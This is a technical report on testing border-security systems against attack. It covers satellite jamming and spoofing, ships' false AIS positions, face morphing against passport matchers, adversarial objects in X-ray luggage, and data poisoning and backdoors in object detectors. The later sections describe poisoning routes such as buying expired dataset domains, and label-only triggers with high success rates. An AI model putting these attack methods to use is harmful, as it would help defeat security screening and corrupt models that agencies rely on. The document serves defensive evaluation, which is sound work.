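A satellite navigation receiver works out its position and the exact time from signals sent by several satellites. Jamming usually makes the receiver lose its position, while spoofing makes it report a wrong position as if it were correct. The basic calculation involves little AI, but a drone's software relies on the result to place its detections on the map.

Evidence from real use is far stronger for jamming than for any attack on a classifier. The Republic's *Europe urgently needs to solve its Russian drone problem, Baltic officials say* reports that Estonia's military and border force have lost surveillance drones to Russian jamming. This is better supported than the retracted 2015 claim about drones on the Mexican border. ERR News' *GPS jamming in Ida-Viru County hampering firefighting work* reports that Estonia's border guard has observed interference with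 drones in the north-east every day for nearly three years. Rescue crews fighting wildfires there could at first fly their drones no higher than about 35 metres. ERR News' *Russia's new jammer increases GPS interference on Estonia's eastern border* reports that the border guard has set up a five-kilometre no-fly zone for drones along the eastern border because of the risk of accidents.

In Deep Sea Reporter's *Tension in the Gulf of Finland* (2025), Commodore Mikko Simola of the Finnish border guard described more or less constant disruption at sea since the spring of 2024. He showed the reporter a map of a case in which the coast guard had to warn a cargo ship that was about to sail into an island.

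A tester can feed false satellite signals into a receiver by cable so that the signals don't reach aircraft or ships. The test should cover jamming and spoofing separately, because software that raises an alarm when the position disappears may do nothing when the position is wrong. A tower doesn't move, so its surveyed coordinates provide an easy check on its receiver. If the tower's clock takes its time from satellites, spoofing could also shift the time stamps used to match its tracks with those from another tower.

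### Ships that report false positions

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which ships report their identity, position, speed and course. International rules require it on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. The position comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so it can be false either because someone outside the ship has spoofed the receiver or because the crew is broadcasting an invented position while the receiver works normally.

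Software can look for signs of whether a false position comes from an outside transmitter or the ship's own crew by comparing ships. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. The study's program predicts each ship's next position from its recent course and speed. It flags a report if the position is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction or on land, or if the speed is above 60 knots. It counts an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in half an hour are implausible. The program then looks for places where unrelated ships' reports went wrong in the same way at the same time, since an outside transmitter affects every ship in range, while a dishonest crew affects only its own.

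They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. The same pattern had appeared there in January. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the program flagged no more than 1% of vessels.

Raymaker and colleagues call their count a lower bound because the method ignores small displacements, short episodes and interference with a single ship. That description is reasonable for the 22 strongest hotspots, but errors can also inflate such counts. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-stage method in *SeaSpoofFinder* and found that data gaps and false jumps back to port could still pass the filters where traffic was dense. They conclude that AIS alone can't establish who was responsible.

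Other sensors can help check the course a ship reports. *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), by the satellite environmental monitoring group SkyTruth, compares the reported course of the tanker *Skipper* with satellite radar and photographs. The US Coast Guard boarded the *Skipper* in December 2025.

| Period in 2025 | Reported course | Other evidence | What follows |
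|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, for 33 minutes | A sudden jump into circles at an Iranian oil terminal | The pattern resembles known interference | Probably spoofing from outside |
| 5–9 July | Towards Iraqi waters | A radar image of 6 July shows no ship at the reported position; a tanker-tracking service placed the ship at Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July | The position on 6 July was false, probably through the crew's doing |
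| Voyage to China and back | An ordinary track | Satellite images agree with it | The reports were accurate when the satellites passed |
| 27 October–8 December | Adrift off Guyana | Photographs, including one at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November | Probably six weeks of falsification |

The two July episodes were only hours apart, but the crew caused one and outside interference caused the other, so an analyst who assumed a single cause would have been wrong about one of them. The radar image is strong evidence because the tanker is 333 metres long and should have been clearly visible. But the image covers a single moment, so for the hours between images the case rests on movements that a real tanker is unlikely to make.

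Finding an empty patch of sea also doesn't show where the ship went. In an earlier investigation, SkyTruth (2023) tried to locate four tankers in the Black Sea using the shore antennas that had picked up their broadcasts. An antenna receives 99% of its AIS messages from within 50 nautical miles, yet one near the Kerch Strait was receiving messages from two tankers whose reported positions were about 400 miles away. That narrowed the search to a few docks and anchorages, and a satellite photograph showed a ship closely resembling one of the tankers at a Russian dock. The analysts couldn't identify the antenna for another tanker, and its location during more than a month of false broadcasts remained unknown.

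Motive and cargo are even harder to establish. The analysts first assumed that the tanker at the dock had come for petroleum, then found that its berth handled sunflower seed oil. They couldn't confirm what it loaded.

Radar can confirm that a ship is where AIS reports it, but not which ship it is. Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026), in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*, describe a tanker, the *New Konk*, that broadcast another vessel's identity number in 2020. A port's radar would have detected a ship at the reported position without revealing the false identity. United Nations inspectors recognised the tanker in satellite images by its size and shape.

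A coastal tower can make the same comparison continuously, but it needs a sensible tolerance. Suppose a ship is travelling at 12 knots, or about 6.2 metres a second, and its last AIS report is two minutes older than the radar measurement. The ship will have moved about 740 metres in that time. If the AIS position can be off by 50 metres and the radar position by 200, a gap of up to 990 metres is no reason for suspicion. The tower can use a much tighter tolerance if it first moves the reported position forward along the ship's course.

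The tester should also check that the radar is independent of satellite navigation. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, warns that a ship's radar display may take its direction from a satellite-based compass, so the picture can start to rotate during interference. On a patrol vessel with such a compass, one jammer could corrupt both the radar picture and the position data it is compared with.

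Comparing radar contacts with AIS broadcasts offers little help in many border cases. Small smuggling boats are usually not required to carry AIS, so a radar contact without a broadcast is normal, and the automatic satellite check that SkyTruth describes covers vessels longer than 80 metres. To test the software for larger ships, an agency can insert false tracks into recorded AIS data and replay them alongside the matching radar recordings, which avoids broadcasting false positions to real ships. The test set should include one displaced ship, many ships displaced together, a borrowed identity and a gap in reception. The tester should score both whether the software raises an alert and whether it can tell these cases apart.

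## Testing face matching and X-ray screening at crossing points

Travellers at an official crossing stand close to a camera in steady light, and some of their vehicles pass through an X-ray scanner. Distance and weather, which weaken attacks on towers, therefore offer little protection here. Travellers may also have supplied one of the two photographs that the face matcher compares, so a tester has to examine both the gate and the passport application, which may have been made years earlier in another country.

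### How a face matcher decides

A face matcher is a neural network that turns a portrait into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several hundred. In training, it learns to give photographs of one person similar vectors and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. To compare a passport photograph p with a live photograph q, many systems calculate the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

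s(p, q) = (p · q) / (|p| |q|).

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the faces are unrelated. The system accepts the pair if s reaches a threshold. Setting the threshold involves the same kind of trade-off as on a tower, in this case between admitting impostors and turning away rightful passport holders.

Scores from different matchers aren't comparable. In slides by Grother, who evaluates face recognition at NIST, a score of 0.41 from a 2025 matcher is a strong match, with a false match rate below one in two million, but a score of 0.56 from a 2014 matcher is a failed match. An auditor can learn almost nothing from a gate's threshold of 0.5 alone, and should ask for the false match rate at that threshold.

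An attacker can falsify the stored photograph, the live view or the model's reading of either one.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Face morph | The stored photograph, which blends two people | At the document application |
| Presentation attack | What the camera sees: a mask, a printed photograph or a screen | At the gate or the photo booth |
| Computed adversarial change | Details calculated to move the vector towards or away from another person's | In an uploaded photograph, or on the traveller's face |

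A morph can deceive people as well as software because it looks like a plausible photograph of either person blended into it. A computed change to a photograph exploits one model's errors, much as the clothing patterns did, so an officer may see at once that the wrong person is standing there. The white-box and transfer tests for towers apply here too, but an applicant who uploads a photograph can alter the file itself, which a person walking past a tower can't do.

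Gates use presentation attack detection to catch masks and screens. Schuckers (2025) lists the approaches defined in an international standard: systems can look passively for signs of a live person, provoke an involuntary reaction such as a change in pupil size, or ask the traveller to blink or smile at a given moment. NIST has evaluated the passive, software-only kind. According to Paravision's *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, a vendor's guide to the results, NIST describes an attack type only if several developers' products detected it well. The described types include a flexible silicone mask and a printed or replayed photograph, but six others have no description. The public results are therefore most informative about attacks that software already detects well, and an agency has to assemble its own test set for the rest.

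### Why one passport can serve two people

Morphing exploits the passport application process. Many countries let applicants supply their own photographs, so an applicant can submit a blend of two people's faces. If the clerk sees a reasonable likeness, the agency issues a passport with the blend as its reference photograph. The other person in the blend can then present the passport at the border and match the photograph too. Checks for forgery find nothing wrong because the passport is genuine. Ngan and Grother (2025) use the term "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on morphing.

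A simplified calculation shows why the matcher accepts both. Suppose two strangers have vectors a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that their similarity is 0. If the morph's vector lies halfway between them, then

m = (a + b) / √2, and s(m, a) = s(m, b) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

A live photograph never matches an older one perfectly. If it typically scores 0.80 against an ordinary passport photograph of the same person, it will score about 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 against the morph. That is above a threshold of 0.30, so both people would pass.

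Now suppose the agency buys a better matcher, which raises the typical same-person score to 0.90 and keeps strangers near 0. The score against the morph also rises to 0.64. The new matcher is less affected by age, lighting and expression, and this helps the morph's two contributors as much as it helps honest travellers. A threshold above 0.64 would stop them, but it would also reject many people whose passport photographs are old or poor.

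Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but NIST's measurements are consistent with this explanation. NIST measures the share of morphs that match both contributors, with each matcher's threshold set to a false match rate of one in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports results for five leading developers that NIST's Mei Ngan presented at a workshop in May 2026. Their algorithms' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. Early results from her research suggest that face recognition is becoming more resistant to morphs, though the attacks are improving too, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs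 offer border security hope*.

NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will eventually help matchers reject morphs. A matcher that can separate twins must require a much closer likeness than a morph usually has.

Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that, according to Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police, a photograph with only 30% of another person's facial features can produce a match. In the simplified calculation, the person who contributes 30% scores about 0.35 with the better matcher, still above the threshold. A test limited to equal blends would not cover this case.

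People have used morphing outside the laboratory. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes Albanian citizens who applied for Slovenian passports through a professional service and whose route to Canada went through Vienna and Warsaw. Ngan and Grother also cite activists who got a photomontage into a German passport, a case the press reported in 2018. They add that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work.

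Nobody knows how common morphs are. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents reported seeing more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six reported at least 50. Those numbers are high enough to take seriously, but people at such a conference are more likely than most to have encountered morphs, and several of them may have counted the same cases.

### What morph detectors catch

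There are two kinds of morph detection. Single-image detection checks only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or blurred edges around the iris. Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, usually taken live at the gate, and looks for signs that the two don't show quite the same person.

NIST tests both kinds on photographs that it keeps from developers. Ngan (2022) shows in a retrospective that early results were very poor, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports them in more detail. By August 2025, according to NIST, some detectors were good enough to be useful in real operations. The table gives the share of morphs caught and the false detection rate, which is the share of genuine photographs that the detector wrongly flags.

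| Date | What the detector had | False detection rate | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | One photograph, or two for one of the four detectors | 1% | None of 323 manually made morphs |
| July 2020 | One photograph | 1% | Generally under 12% |
| July 2020 | A second, trusted photograph (best detectors) | 10% | At least 84% |
| August 2025 | One photograph, from morphing software used in training | 1% | Up to 100% |
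| August 2025 | One photograph, from unfamiliar morphing software | Not given | Can fall well below 40% |
| August 2025 | A second, trusted photograph (best cases) | Not given | 72% to 90% |
| May 2026 | A second, trusted photograph (one leading detector) | 1% | About 72% |

Single-image detectors learn the traces that particular morphing programs leave, so a perfect score on morphs from those programs does not reliably predict how well a detector will do on morphs from others. Differential detectors depend more on the identity of the face and do better on morphs from unfamiliar programs. An agency comparing products should therefore ask which morphing methods the developer trained on and test with others. Test sets need to include morphs made with diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology finds these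 the hardest to detect, and NIST has added two such methods to its evaluation.

The German company secunet reports that its differential detector caught 82% of high-quality, manually made morphs in NIST's test at a false detection rate of about 1%, and 94% at a rate of about 4%. The company selected these figures from a larger set of results, so the 82% doesn't contradict the 72% in the table.

A false detection rate of even 1% produces many false alarms at a busy airport. Suppose 10,000 travellers a day use the gates and one of them carries a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs at that rate would flag about 100 honest travellers a day and catch the morph on roughly seven days out of ten, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. The results table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page uses a stricter rate of 0.3%. That would reduce the false alarms to about 30 a day, but the same detector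 would miss more morphs.

In the 2020 tests, most single-image detectors flagged the majority of printed and scanned photographs, including genuine ones. A threshold chosen for high-resolution images also produced more false detections on low-resolution ones. These detectors are old, but an agency that accepts photographs by post should still test any new detector on its own scans.

Officers are not a reliable substitute. In research with more than 570 participants, border guards averaged 64.7% accuracy when they had a second photograph to compare, and specialists in face comparison averaged 72.6%, according to the EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026). Those figures count both missed morphs and false alarms, so they can't be compared directly with NIST's. Training may not help much. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde found that untrained observers accepted just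 over two-thirds of equal blends, and that explaining morphs to them improved this by only 10%. Robertson would rather assign people with an unusual natural talent for recognising strangers.

### What NIST advises agencies to do

Ngan and Grother tell agencies to choose a threshold according to the expected number of morphs and the staff available to investigate alarms. For example, a passport office that can review 50 photographs a day might set its threshold to keep daily false detections below that number. A lower threshold makes sense where fraud is more likely, such as in remote applications, because the office can send flagged applicants to have a photograph taken in person.

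Morph detection is harder to use at automated gates, because every false detection adds to the travellers the face matcher already rejects. The guidance suggests two ways to reduce rejections, and both have drawbacks. An agency could make the face matcher less strict, but this admits more ordinary impostors and, by the calculation above, makes morphs easier to match. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision. That exemption should depend on the date of issue as well as the country, because a passport issued just before the rules changed may stay valid for years.

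An alarm should start an investigation. If a passport office has only the submitted photograph, NIST recommends inspecting it for traces of blending, reading the information stored in the file, and retrieving the applicant's earlier photographs for comparison. The office can also search its whole database. An honest renewal photograph should match the applicant's earlier photographs with very high scores, whereas a morph tends to match them with high but lower scores. For a first application, a strong resemblance to somebody already in the database is suspicious. If doubts remain, the office rejects the application, keeps the evidence and requires a trusted photograph.

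An officer takes the flagged traveller aside and looks for differences in permanent features, such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears. The officer then takes a new, high-quality photograph and compares three scores: the passport against the gate photograph, the passport against the new photograph, and the two live photographs against each other. In a hypothetical case, these are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.95. The 0.95 shows that the matcher works well on this traveller. If rightful holders of two-year-old passports normally score 0.85, then 0.60 with a good live photograph suggests a morph. The same score on a nine-year-old passport would be weaker evidence, since ageing, injury and surgery also lower scores. A fingerprint or iris scan stored in the passport can provide better evidence, because officials often collect these in person.

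Ngan suggests starting with a behind-the-scenes pilot, in which staff investigate the morph detector's alarms afterwards and stop nobody because of them. Some people using morphed photos would get through, as they presumably do already, but the agency would learn the detector's real false detection rate and get a first, incomplete idea of how many morphs it faces.

### Taking the photograph at the issuing office

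This detection is necessary because applicants can submit photos of unknown origin. NIST considers photographing applicants in the presence of a trained official the most effective way to prevent this. Busch lists Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary as countries that photograph applicants when they apply. Finland was working on an alternative in which the photo studio digitally signs the photo and sends it straight to the passport office.

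Germany's experience shows how long such a change can take. The country changed its rules for official photographs in May 2025, and its state printing company has installed photo terminals at around 5,500 locations. That August, municipalities took only about half of the photographs on site. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or a cloud service. Some of these methods may be secure, since German rules allow cloud delivery under specified procedures, but an inspector abroad can't tell from the passport which method was used.

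Unattended photo booths cut staff costs but expose the issuing office to presentation attacks. Somebody could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the camera, and without good presentation attack detection the booth would certify it as a live photograph. German rules require staff to be able to see the terminals at all times, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting rooms that had enough space.

A border agency can't require other countries to take passport photos live, so it still has to test its gates. With consenting volunteers and test documents that work only on isolated equipment, a tester can count how many morphs get both contributors through the whole system. If both people match 180 of 200 morphs and the morph detector flags 140 of those 180, the gate has let through 40, or 20% of the total. The tester should try several live photographs of each person and pair volunteers who resemble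 each other, because random pairs would make the system look safer than it is. An international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, similarly rates morphs by how many live photographs they match on how many different systems.

### What an X-ray detector sees

X-ray screening looks for objects in bags and vehicles. A scanner sends X-rays through the load and measures how much comes out on the other side. For a single material of thickness x, the remaining intensity is

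I = I₀ exp(−μx),

where I₀ is the original intensity and μ depends on the material and its density. When objects overlap, their μx values add up, so one point in the picture can combine a shoe, a laptop and a knife. Surface colour and print have almost no effect, which makes the printed patterns from the camera tests useless here.

A single X-ray measurement can't separate the effect of material from that of thickness. A hypothetical 2-centimetre block with μ = 0.5 per centimetre and a 2-millimetre plate with μ = 5 per centimetre both have μx = 1, so each lets through 37% of the rays. Many scanners therefore measure at two energies. If μ falls to 0.4 for the block and 2.5 for the plate at the higher energy, the block lets through 45% and the plate 61%, and the scanner can tell them apart. It then colours the picture by estimated material, and an object detector searches it much as it would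 a photograph.

These detectors make mistakes even without an attack. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) report in *CRaFT-XDet* that their new baggage detector finds 93.9% of prohibited items when it only has to separate threats from harmless objects, so it misses about 6%. They name overlapping objects and differences between scanners as continuing obstacles, so a result from one manufacturer's scanner may not hold for another's.

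### X-Adv and its limits

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) describes the best-known physical attack on X-ray detectors. The researchers computed the shapes of small objects that disrupt detection when packed near a prohibited item. They 3D-printed the objects, put them in luggage with ordinary belongings and collected 80 images from a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They then tested the attack on different detectors from the ones they had used to compute the shapes.

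The table gives each detector's score, from 0 to 100, for finding and naming prohibited items. DOAM is a detector designed for X-ray images.

| Printed objects in the luggage | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 95 |
| In the positions computed for the attack | 33 | 25 |
| Slightly shifted and rotated from those positions | 51 | 57 |
| In random positions | 76 | 76 |

The attack clearly still worked in the scanner, but the best case overstates the danger. Objects shift in luggage, so the lower rows are probably closer to what an attacker could achieve. The main physical comparison also lacks a control with ordinary objects of the same size. The digital tests included one, and it lowered DOAM's score by only 6 points, compared with 51 for the computed objects.

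The scores also don't measure how many items the detectors missed. A detector that finds a knife but calls it scissors loses points, although an inspector would still open the bag. Liu and colleagues computed a second version of the attack in software, designed to hide items from the detector rather than make it mislabel them. This version caused 1,632 misses, compared with 1,274 for the original, but the detector's overall score fell only to 39, compared with 23 under the original. An agency that ranked attacks by this score would rank the more dangerous one lower.

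Liu and colleagues used the commercial scanner's images but trained their own detectors, because the manufacturer keeps its detection software secret. Human inspectors also normally look at the images, and the trial didn't measure whether they would have noticed the item. In their November 2026 review, Hossain and colleagues still cite *X-Adv* as their example of a physical attack. Later trials may exist, but *X-Adv* remains the main public evidence, and an agency that plans to rely on an X-ray detector should commission a test with its own scanner and software.

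### Vehicle scanning at American crossings

The larger weakness at US land crossings is that most vehicles enter without a large-scale scan. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's January testimony to Congress, reports that CBP scanned 8% of passenger vehicles in fiscal year 2024, up from 2% in 2020, and 27% of commercial vehicles, up from 16%. Congress had asked for a plan to scan every vehicle by 2027. Of the 153 large scanners CBP had contracted for, 52 were fully operational in February 2025, and CBP didn't expect to finish installing the rest until December 2029.

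The new scanners stand ahead of the inspection booth, so they can scan most traffic instead of only the vehicles officers pick out. Officers then examine the images for hidden people or contraband and send suspicious vehicles to be searched by hand or with dogs or smaller scanners. CBP doesn't always have enough staff to run the machines and read the images. The scanners were available 90% of the time on average in 2024, against a target of 95%. CBP's plans also omitted nine crossings on the south-west border that handle 38% of that border's passenger vehicles, mainly because the three busiest lack space.

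One of the programme's key requirements is to inspect every "high-risk" commercial vehicle. GAO also found that CBP had never clearly defined "high-risk" and so didn't report whether it met the requirement, which makes the programme harder to audit. CBP agreed to define its measures.

AI assistance isn't yet part of this routine. CBP has a separate programme to connect its scanners and add automation, but GAO reported in June 2026 that officials had removed AI anomaly detection from the programme because the technology was not mature enough. The officials considered it to be in "demonstration status" and may add it later. This decision applies only to CBP's programme, and AI detection may be in operational use in other countries or at airport baggage checks.

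CBP's integration programme therefore has no model for an attack like *X-Adv* to target, and even a successful attack on a future model would matter less than coverage. Suppose CBP scans vehicles at random and finds contraband in 90% of the scanned vehicles that carry it. At 8% coverage, it would catch 7.2% of all vehicles carrying contraband. CBP has estimated that the scanners it had bought for the south-west border by March 2023 could eventually cover up to 40% of passenger vehicles. At 40% coverage, it would catch 36%, or 18% if an attack halved the detection rate. Real selection isn't random, since officers choose some vehicles because they look suspicious, but coverage would still matter more.

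CBP can prepare for the software now by storing scans with the results of the searches that followed, including searches of a random sample of vehicles that looked harmless. Without that sample, the records would contain only the contraband that officers already know how to spot. As with the models that describe scenes, later tests should reflect whether the software only advises an officer or can dismiss a case on its own. If it can clear vehicles without an officer's review, any contraband it misses will get through, so the agency needs to run physical attack trials before switching it on.

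## How poisoned training data gets in and what it does

Poisoned training data corrupts the model itself, whereas patterned clothing, face morphs and false radio signals act on a finished model. The resulting error reaches every tower or gate that runs the poisoned model. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case at a border, so the evidence comes from experiments and suppliers' statements about their training data.

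### Routes into the training data

New border towers seem to use models trained on older border footage. GovTech's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* (2026), a reprint from the San Diego Union-Tribune, reports that GDIT's towers run software from Phoenix-based PureTech Systems, "trained on years of footage from earlier systems". GDIT's Mike Wagner had told Defense One about a training provider without naming it.

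The two reports agree, but they aren't independent, because both quote Wagner and neither quotes PureTech or CBP on the training. Wagner said the models learned from "what operationally has been seen on the border", which could mean archived video or new scenes staged to resemble old cases. Neither report identifies the cameras, the people who labelled the footage or any check on their work. These details matter because CBP is buying the towers, most recently under a $71 million task order that FedScoop reported.

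The attacker is more likely to be someone with access to the archive or its labels than a stranger who walked past a camera, since a passerby in 2012 could hardly have planned to corrupt a model trained a decade later. Reused labels can also carry over accidental errors, such as groups of people labeled as cattle.

The table lists the main routes.

| Route | Who could use it | What they control | Public evidence |
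|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Anyone with a small budget | Pictures, but usually not their labels | Researchers showed that the route was open and did no harm |
| Pretrained models | The model's maker, or an intruder there | Potentially the whole training process | Many experiments |
| Contracted labelling | An annotator or the labelling company | Boxes and class names | Experiments |
| Footage from older systems | People with access to the archive | Recordings and old labels | A supplier's account that such training takes place |
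| Operator corrections | Operators, and indirectly the people they watch | Judgements on recent alerts | No confirmed use for retraining towers |
| Automatic retraining | Anyone who can appear on camera | New scenes | One manufacturer's ambiguous claim |

Public datasets matter even if a developer trains mostly on border footage, because the general-purpose model the developer starts from was usually trained on pictures collected online. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations find it too expensive to gather and label enough data themselves.

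Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed website's domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

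Older collections have more expired addresses, which makes face recognition more vulnerable. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought the addresses of at least 0.17% of the pictures in VGG Face and 0.61% of those in FaceScrub, which both attach a name to each portrait. The buyer can't change the name but can replace the portrait with one of another person. FaceScrub publishes digital fingerprints of its files that would expose the swap, but nearly all the download programs that Carlini and colleagues examined didn't check them.

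The researchers bought some of the expired domains to see who was still downloading from them. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted the recommended file checks, so the present risk for those six is lower than the 2023 prices suggest.

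A pretrained model is a more direct route. The malicious files found on Hugging Face in 2024 contained code that attacked the developer's computer, but a backdoor in a model's parameters needs no malicious code, so a malware scan won't find it.

### Four kinds of damage

Wrong labels, the crudest kind of poisoning, make a model less accurate in general. Suppose an annotator labels 30% of the people in a set of similar pictures as "cow", at random. If the detector gives such pictures a score of p for "person", a common form of the average loss is

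−[0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)],

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the score for a perfectly visible person towards 0.7, and a tower with a threshold of 0.75 would miss them.

A targeted attack concentrates the bad examples on whatever the attacker wants the model to get wrong, such as one type of truck. If those trucks make up 50 of 20,000 test pictures, a model that misclassifies all of them loses only 0.25 percentage points of overall accuracy. A tester would have to check the results for that type of truck separately to notice.

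A backdoor makes the error depend on a trigger. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the attacker's aim as a sum that training should make as small as possible. In this report's notation, it is

Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(T(x); θ), η(y)) over poisoned examples,

where T(x) is the picture with the trigger added and η(y) is the false answer the attacker wants. The first part is small when the model performs normally on clean data, and the second is small when it makes the chosen error in the presence of the trigger. An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first part. An attacker who supplies poisoned data doesn't need to run the calculation, because the victim's training software treats all the examples alike and minimizes both parts.

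*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with wrong labels on two public sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors worked at least 97% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 3.3 percentage points, even when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. These tests used simple classifiers on easy tasks, and object detectors have proved harder to corrupt.

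Correctly labelled examples can also mislead training. The attacker adds a trigger to pictures but leaves the labels true, so an inspector comparing the two finds no mistake. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which places the trigger in empty background. The label "nothing here" is accurate, but the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object and may later ignore a real object that carries it. The attack depends on this side effect of training, so it tends to be less reliable. In the paper's tests on photographs, where the trigger's size varied with the object's, the method hid 32% to 38% of objects. A version trained with triggers of different sizes hid 55% to 80%.

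*Mirage* (2026) applies backdoors that use correctly labelled training examples to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. GDIT's new towers carry lidar as well as cameras and radar, so an agency that checks only its image data would miss any poisoned lidar data.

### From BadNets to military vehicles

Research on backdoors in image models goes back to *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. Smith and Ingram reproduce one of its examples, in which a model recognises a stop sign but reports a speed limit when the sign has a yellow square on it. In 2022, Chan and colleagues extended the idea to object detectors with *BadDet*. Detectors can fail in more ways than models that give a whole picture one label. *BadDet* made them report an object that wasn't there, give one object the wrong class, give every object in the scene the wrong class, or overlook an object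 altogether. At a border, reporting an absent object would be a false alarm, and overlooking a real one would be a missed detection.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a version of *BadDet* on military vehicles. They assembled 1,456 public images containing 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks. They added a visible patch to some of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck". They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on this data and measured how often a patch in a test image produced this false label. The ranges in the table cover nine patch sizes. The accuracy column gives the F1 score, which combines misses and false reports on a scale from 0 to 100.

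| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Patched images misclassified as trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94 | Not applicable |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75 | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95 | Not applicable |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

For comparison, the original *BadDet* attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 49% and 76% of the time on two civilian datasets at a poisoning rate of 30%. On the military images, the attack worked well only at rates that noticeably worsened the detector's performance, so a tester with a clean test set would probably have rejected the model.

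A more serious problem with calling the result a backdoor is that the detectors often misclassified clean images as trucks at a similar or even higher rate than patched ones. The patch may therefore have had no effect, and the detectors may simply have learned from hundreds of wrong labels to classify many things as trucks. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this, yet conclude that military detectors are "indeed vulnerable" to the attack. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that large numbers of wrong labels harm a military detector.

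The dataset was also small, and its public pictures were mostly taken from the ground and showed vehicles large in the frame. The team added the patches digitally and didn't test a printed one on a real vehicle.

### Physical triggers

Dunnett and colleagues found that earlier research had overstated how well backdoors work on detectors. A detector can draw two boxes around one object, and researchers had counted an attack as successful if either box had the false class. In a retest of *BadDet* on everyday photographs, three detectors reported the attacker's class for more than 99% of objects with the trigger, but still reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them. A tower that reports both "cow" and "person" may well still raise the alarm, so testers should record whether the true label disappears.

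Dunnett and colleagues also compared an attacker who can alter only the training data with one who controls the training itself, as a supplier might, and can add a penalty whenever the model recognises an object that carries the trigger. They trained detectors on pictures of road signs with a trigger added by computer, then tested them on similar pictures and on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger. The table shows how often the signs disappeared from the detectors' output. For the attacker who alters only data, it gives the result from the best of three methods.

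| Detector | Data only, computer-added trigger | Data only, physical trigger | Control of training, computer-added trigger | Control of training, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13% | 8% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 51% | 93% | 66% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. The results for FCOS and Faster R-CNN fit that conclusion, but the attack hid 70% of real signs from DINO, so an agency can't assume that its own detector is resistant. The results suggest that an agency should worry more about a supplier who controls training than about an outsider who slips in poisoned images.

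Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, report a much stronger attack by someone who can change only labels, such as a labelling contractor. Their trigger is a spatial relationship between a person and a common object, which already occurs in ordinary photographs. The attacker finds pictures that contain it and falsifies their labels without editing the images, so T(x) = x in the earlier formula. The researchers changed labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training pictures, or 1.5%. The backdoored detectors made the chosen error more than 95% of the time in real video, at distances of 1 to 17 metres and under different lighting and viewing angles.

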